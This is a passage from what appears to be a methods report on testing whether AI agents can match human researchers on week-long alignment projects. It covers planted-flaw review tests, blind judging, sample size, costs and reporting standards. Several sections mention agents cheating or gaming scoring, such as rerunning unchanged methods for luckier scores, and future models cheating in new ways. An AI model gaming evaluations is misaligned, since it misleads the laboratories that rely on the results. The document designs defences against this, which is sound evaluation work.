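| One person and one agent | 14% | 12% |

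The agent is the better single reviewer, but adding a second agent reduces the share of missed flaws only from 30% to 24%, while adding a person instead reduces it to 14%. A laboratory that looked only at individual scores would choose two agents and miss more flaws than with any other pair. Some flaws are hard for everyone, so two reviewers can miss the same flaw without sharing a bias, and investigators should therefore compare the pairs on the same flaws.

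Investigators can test overall assessments in a similar way. They train some models with a hidden flaw and others without one, then give people and agents a file of experimental reports on each model. Some reports rely on the same faulty measurement. Each side estimates the probability that each model has the flaw. If one side gives 100 models a 1% probability each and ten turn out to be flawed, its assessments are far too confident, however good its individual analyses are.

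The laboratory effect applies to these tests too, because reviewers who know that somebody has planted flaws will search harder than usual. A laboratory could slip a few flawed papers into its normal review work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. The reviewers would have to agree in advance that this might happen, and someone outside the review would keep a list of the flawed papers and withdraw them before anyone relied on them.

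## A worked protocol for alignment research

Suppose three laboratories run a study to find out whether they can hand week-long empirical alignment projects to an agent system. The study's figures are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

The claim is that the agent system is non-inferior to individual alignment researchers on such projects, with a margin of half a grade on a scale from 1 to 10. The investigators set the margin by asking the laboratories' research leads what difference in grade would be too small to change what they do with a finished project. The claim covers single projects, not overall safety assessments, which can fail because many projects share one error.

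### Arms, people, problems and budgets

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| In one arm, researchers work alone with their usual AI tools. In the other, the agent system works without human help. | These are the laboratories' two options for each project. |
| An agent built on a two-year-old model also attempts each problem once. | If its papers don't score clearly below the researchers' papers, the grades can't tell good work from bad. |
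| Researchers need a year of technical work in AI safety and a paper in the problem's area. | They resemble the staff who would otherwise do the project. |
| The sampling frame is every empirical project the laboratories started in the past year that one person could finish in about a week, including abandoned ones. | A list of successes would leave out problems on which people fail. |
| The investigators remove projects whose results or records could be in the model's training data. | The agent could otherwise remember the answer. |
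| They draw 6 problems with a clear metric and 10 open-ended ones at random. | In this example, 37.5% of the frame has a clear metric, so a simple average gives each stratum its proper weight. |
| Each of 32 researchers attempts one problem, with two researchers per problem, assigned at random among those qualified for it. | Nobody's skill affects more than one problem, and nobody picks a favourite. |
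| Both sides have seven days, 40 hours on one high-end chip and, where there is a metric, 20 scored submissions. Researchers work up to 50 hours. | Both sides can run the same experiments and get the same feedback. |
| The agent makes six runs per problem, each with at most $3,000 in model fees, and all six count. | The cap stops a run from launching hundreds of copies, and counting every run rules out a best-of-six comparison. |

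Chen and colleagues used the same two eligibility requirements for researchers in their August study. The investigators must also test the problems and repair any faults before their own study starts. For each problem, a person tries to exploit the scoring and then solves the problem honestly, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal.

The human researchers can use their coding assistants, as in *AppSci-Bench*, where participants could use one built on the same model as the agent. The investigators set a fixed list of permitted tools and ban only the agent system under test.

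Each researcher works on a study computer that records the screen and the hours worked. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' biological abilities, used screen capture to confirm that participants hired through a freelancing platform weren't using AI. It also told participants that their pay didn't depend on the hours they reported, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The investigators also adopt this pay rule and add a bonus for highly graded work.

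### Sealed tests and blind judging

Every attempt ends with a short paper, the code and the logs. Scoring then has five steps:

1. Each contestant names one final method or main conclusion and can't change it afterwards. This prevents a choice based on the sealed result.
2. Someone outside both arms runs the sealed test. If the problem has a metric, this person retrains the method with fresh random seeds and scores it on data from a new source. For an open-ended problem, he or she repeats the main experiment on a model or dataset chosen before the study.
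3. Auditors compare every paper with its code, logs and recordings, using one checklist for both sides. They write a list of discrepancies in standard wording.
4. An editor puts the papers into one template and removes anything that names the author.
5. Nine judges per problem each read both researchers' papers and two of the six agent papers, along with the sealed results and the lists of discrepancies. They submit their grades before any discussion and then guess who wrote each paper.

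Each researcher's paper therefore gets nine grades and each agent paper three. A lenient judge raises both sides' grades equally, because every judge reads two papers from each side. Three of the nine judges also read the paper by the older model. The investigators don't tell judges how many papers come from each source.

The primary outcome is the gap in mean grade. For each problem, the investigators subtract the researchers' average grade from the agent's, then average the 16 gaps. They report the judges' guesses alongside the result.

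### Refusals, dropouts and flagged attempts

The rules for unusual attempts can move the result by more than half the margin, so the investigators fix them in advance.

*Refusals.* An agent or researcher who refuses a problem gets the lowest grade, 1, because the laboratory would have no research to use. If an agent refuses one of the 16 problems and would otherwise have averaged 5 on it, its overall mean falls by 4/16 = 0.25 grades. Jaffe and Sherburn treated refusals as missing data when Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused one of the study's eight tasks. That approach suits a study of ability, so the investigators also report a second analysis that treats refusals as missing.

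*Dropouts.* The investigators replace any researcher who leaves, whatever the reason. Researchers who are stuck are more likely to leave, so replacing them may raise the human average, which would make the claim harder to prove. Grading unfinished work instead would help the agents. If 4 of the 32 researchers left and their work got a 2 instead of a 5, the human average would fall by 0.375 grades. The investigators also report the result with unfinished work graded.

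*Technical failures.* Either side gets one restart after an outage. Someone who hasn't seen any results decides whether it qualifies.

*Extra time.* Nobody gets any, because an extension like the one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* would favour one side.

*Flagged attempts.* An attempt gets a 1 if the auditors find cheating, because a false result can mislead a laboratory more than no result would. A second analysis instead grades the last version without cheating, much as TasteVal does.

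The rule on cheating also has to cover ordinary human habits. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 agent methods, and 26 of those were unchanged methods run again in the hope of a luckier score. Human researchers may do this too. The limit of 20 submissions discourages it because each rerun uses one up, and retraining with fresh seeds removes the benefit.

### How many problems and researchers

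The study succeeds if the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the gap is above −0.5. The investigators want an 80% chance of success if agents and researchers are equally good. With the normal approximation, the standard error can then be at most

0.5 / (1.645 + 0.842) = 0.201,

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false claim and 0.842 to the 80% chance of success.

The table uses the variance formula and the example variances from earlier (0.25 for the true gap across problems, 0.36 for human attempts and 0.09 for agent runs), with six runs per problem. It leaves out noise from judges.

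| Problems | Researchers per problem | Human attempts | Standard error | Low enough? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 0.219 | no | 66% |
| 16 | 2 | 32 | 0.167 | yes | 89% |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 0.161 | yes | 91% |

The last column accounts for the wider interval needed when there are few problems. With 16 problems, the two constants rise to 1.753 and 0.866, and the highest acceptable standard error falls from 0.201 to 0.191.

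Disagreement among judges adds noise to the comparison. In the NeurIPS experiment, reviewers' personal opinions of a paper had a variance of 1.27. Each side's papers get 288 grades in total (32 × 9 and 96 × 3), so this disagreement adds 2 × 1.27/288 to the variance of the gap. The standard error rises from 0.167 to 0.191, which lowers the chance of success to about 80% and leaves no room for more noise. Judges who can see sealed results may disagree less than conference reviewers, and a pilot could measure how much they disagree.

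With this standard error, the agents pass if their observed average is no more than 0.16 grades below the researchers'. The chance of success is sensitive to several assumptions:

- If the agents are really 0.2 grades worse, which is well within the margin, it falls to about 44%.
- Under the European Medicines Agency's stricter 2.5% rule, it is about 68%.
- If judges differ in how much they like agents' work, with a standard deviation of 0.4 grades, and 48 judges share the reading, it is about 77%. Two more problems would make up for this.

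The study is too small to support separate claims about each stratum. The 95% interval would be about ±0.8 grades for the six problems with a metric and ±0.55 for the ten open-ended ones. The investigators still report both gaps, because a large difference between them would matter to anyone deciding which projects to hand over to agents.

### What the study costs

Jaffe and Sherburn report an average cost of $9,123 per expert attempt, with pay at $119 an hour. That amount covers roughly 75 hours of work, so a 50-hour week leaves money for a bonus. They also estimate that each task took 30 hours to design and build. The table is based on the assumptions that a review takes three hours and that builders and judges earn the same hourly rate as the experts.

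| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human attempts | 32 × $9,123 | $292,000 |
| Building the problems | 16 × 30 hours × $119 | $57,000 |
| Agent runs, at the price of Opus 5.5 in TasteVal | 96 × $282 | $27,000 |
| Reviews, including 48 of the older model's papers | 624 × 3 hours × $119 | $223,000 |
| Total | | $599,000 |

Auditors, recruitment and the older model's runs would add to this. The problems could also cost much more, because TasteVal's tasks are designed to be quick to score. At 100 hours each, 16 problems would cost $190,000. Model fees would total $288,000 if the agents used their whole allowance. A third arm, in which researchers work with the agent system, would need another 32 attempts, costing $292,000 before reviews.

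At these prices, 24 problems with one researcher each would cost about $305,000 for building the problems and running the human attempts, compared with $349,000 for 16 problems with two researchers each. The 24-problem design would also be slightly more precise. The investigators still choose 16 because assigning two researchers to each problem shows how much people differ on the same problem. If the laboratories only wanted to measure the overall gap, 24 problems would be the better choice.

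### Registering the plan

Before the first attempt, the investigators deposit the plan in a public registry that records the date. The FDA recommends that a protocol for a reader study include the hypothesis, the success criteria, the reasons for the numbers of cases and readers, and the randomisation procedure. It also recommends specifying an alternative analysis in case the assumptions of the main one fail. Here, one extreme gap could make the interval unreliable, so the plan includes a bootstrap over problems as the alternative, with the conditions for using it.

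The problems have to stay secret, but the investigators can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the problem files, a short code that would change if anyone altered a file. When the files become public, outsiders can check them against the fingerprint.

The investigators also record forecasts before the runs, because without a record people can easily believe afterwards that they had expected the result. Before the runs in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents completed nearly all of the engineering by themselves.

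### When a newer model appears during the study

Building the problems, recruiting researchers and judging the papers could take nine months. In TasteVal, the chip-time advantage of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in nine months. Models' final scores relative to the experts rose more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, but they would still increase by about 50% over the same period.

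The investigators can reduce the delay by running the agents last. The 32 human attempts take months to arrange, but all 96 agent runs can fit in one week. If the investigators choose the model just before that week, it will be about four months old instead of nine when the results appear. The registered plan has to state the rule for choosing the model, such as taking the publicly available model that ranks highest on a named index on a given date, so that the investigators can't try several and keep the best. From that date, they freeze the version, instructions and tools, because a change halfway through would mix results from different systems.

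After the study, there are three ways to deal with newer models.

| Option | Cost per new model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let the result stand for the frozen version | none | It soon describes a model that nobody uses. |
| Compare the new model with the stored human attempts | about $233,000 | Problems may leak, and human practice changes. |
| Repeat the whole study with new problems and people | about $599,000 | The result is again months late. |

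If the frozen version passes, a stronger successor will probably pass too, though it may refuse more often or cheat in new ways. If the frozen version fails, the result gives little information about its successor.

Jaffe and Sherburn reused their human attempts for 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. Because a program scores the results, testing another model takes only 48 runs, or about $14,000 at the price of Opus 5.5. Reuse is much more expensive with human judges, because new judges have to grade the stored papers together with the new ones. Standards drift, and a batch containing only agent papers couldn't be blind. The grading takes 576 reviews, which make up most of the $233,000.

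Each reuse of the problems increases the risk of a leak. By the end of the first study, 32 researchers and 48 judges know some of the problems, and the agent's developer may have stored them in its usage logs. The investigators need an agreement that the developer won't keep those logs or train on them. The FDA recommends that studies reusing test data draw cases at random from a growing pool, retire cases that no longer reflect current practice, and use new readers each time.

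Following that advice, the investigators could replace four of the 16 problems each time. Eight new human attempts would cost $73,000. If the agent did much better on the 12 old problems than on the 4 new ones, they would suspect a leak. But the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 0.44 grades, so this check would catch a leak only if it raised the agent's scores on the old problems by about a full grade.

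Stored human attempts also become outdated as researchers' tools improve. A year later, a new agent would be compared with researchers who had last year's assistants, which favours the agent. If the original 32 researchers happened to do badly, every later model would also look better by comparison. The investigators therefore stop using the attempts after one year and state the date of the human attempts in every claim.

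### A reporting checklist

Reports on AI benchmarks often omit details that readers need to interpret a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Forty-nine had a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the human participants.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline explain why they have none.

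Medicine has separate standards for different kinds of study:

- STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or modified 18 items of an older checklist. Its items, listed in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, include the reason for the sample size, the handling of missing data, and whether outsiders can audit stored outputs.
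- CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items, including the version of the algorithm, the skills its users need, and an analysis of errors.
- DECIDE-AI covers early use in real care, including safety and how people work with the system, as *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains. According to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, it has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. It would be most useful for an arm in which researchers work with agents.

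*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials, which followed a median of 90% of the CONSORT-AI recommendations. But the trial reports often omitted the algorithm version, without which a study of research agents can't be repeated, as well as details of access to the system or its code and references to a protocol.

Adapted to comparisons of research, these standards suggest that a report should include

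1. the claim, margin, primary outcome and registered plan, with every later change and its reason;
2. the exact model version, instructions, tools and budget, and every human intervention;
3. the number of researchers, their qualifications, recruitment and pay;
4. the time, tools and feedback on each side, and every difference between the two tests;
5. the sampling frame and the problems dropped at each step, with reasons;
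6. the reason for the sample size, and an interval that allows for variation among problems, people, runs and judges;
7. who judged the work, what they knew about its source, and how often they guessed it;
8. what happened to every attempt, including refusals, dropouts and flagged ones;
9. an analysis of serious errors on both sides;
10. where outsiders can find the code, logs and papers, or why they can't.

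The next table scores three published comparisons on seven points from this list. A "no" can mean that the design was flawed or that the report left out the information.

| | Wen and colleagues (April 2026) | Chen and colleagues (August 2026) | Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the model and its budget | yes | yes | yes |
| Describes the researchers | partly: two of the authors | yes: 28 researchers | yes: 24 experts |
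| Gives both sides the same task and feedback | no: people tuned known methods | no: people saw no scores | yes |
| Draws problems from a sampling frame | no: one chosen problem | no: ten chosen failures | no: eight purpose-built tasks |
| Gives an interval for the comparison | no | partly: only for the time agents took to overtake people | partly: omits variation among experts |
| Reports cheating by agents | partly: the methods but no rate | yes: 2.4% of methods | yes |
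| Releases code and problems | yes | yes | partly: withholds the tasks to prevent leaks |

TasteVal comes closest to the protocol. It could still widen its interval to allow for variation among experts, using data already collected. Unequal feedback and a missing sampling frame are harder to repair, because investigators have to decide how to give feedback and define the sampling frame before the first attempt.
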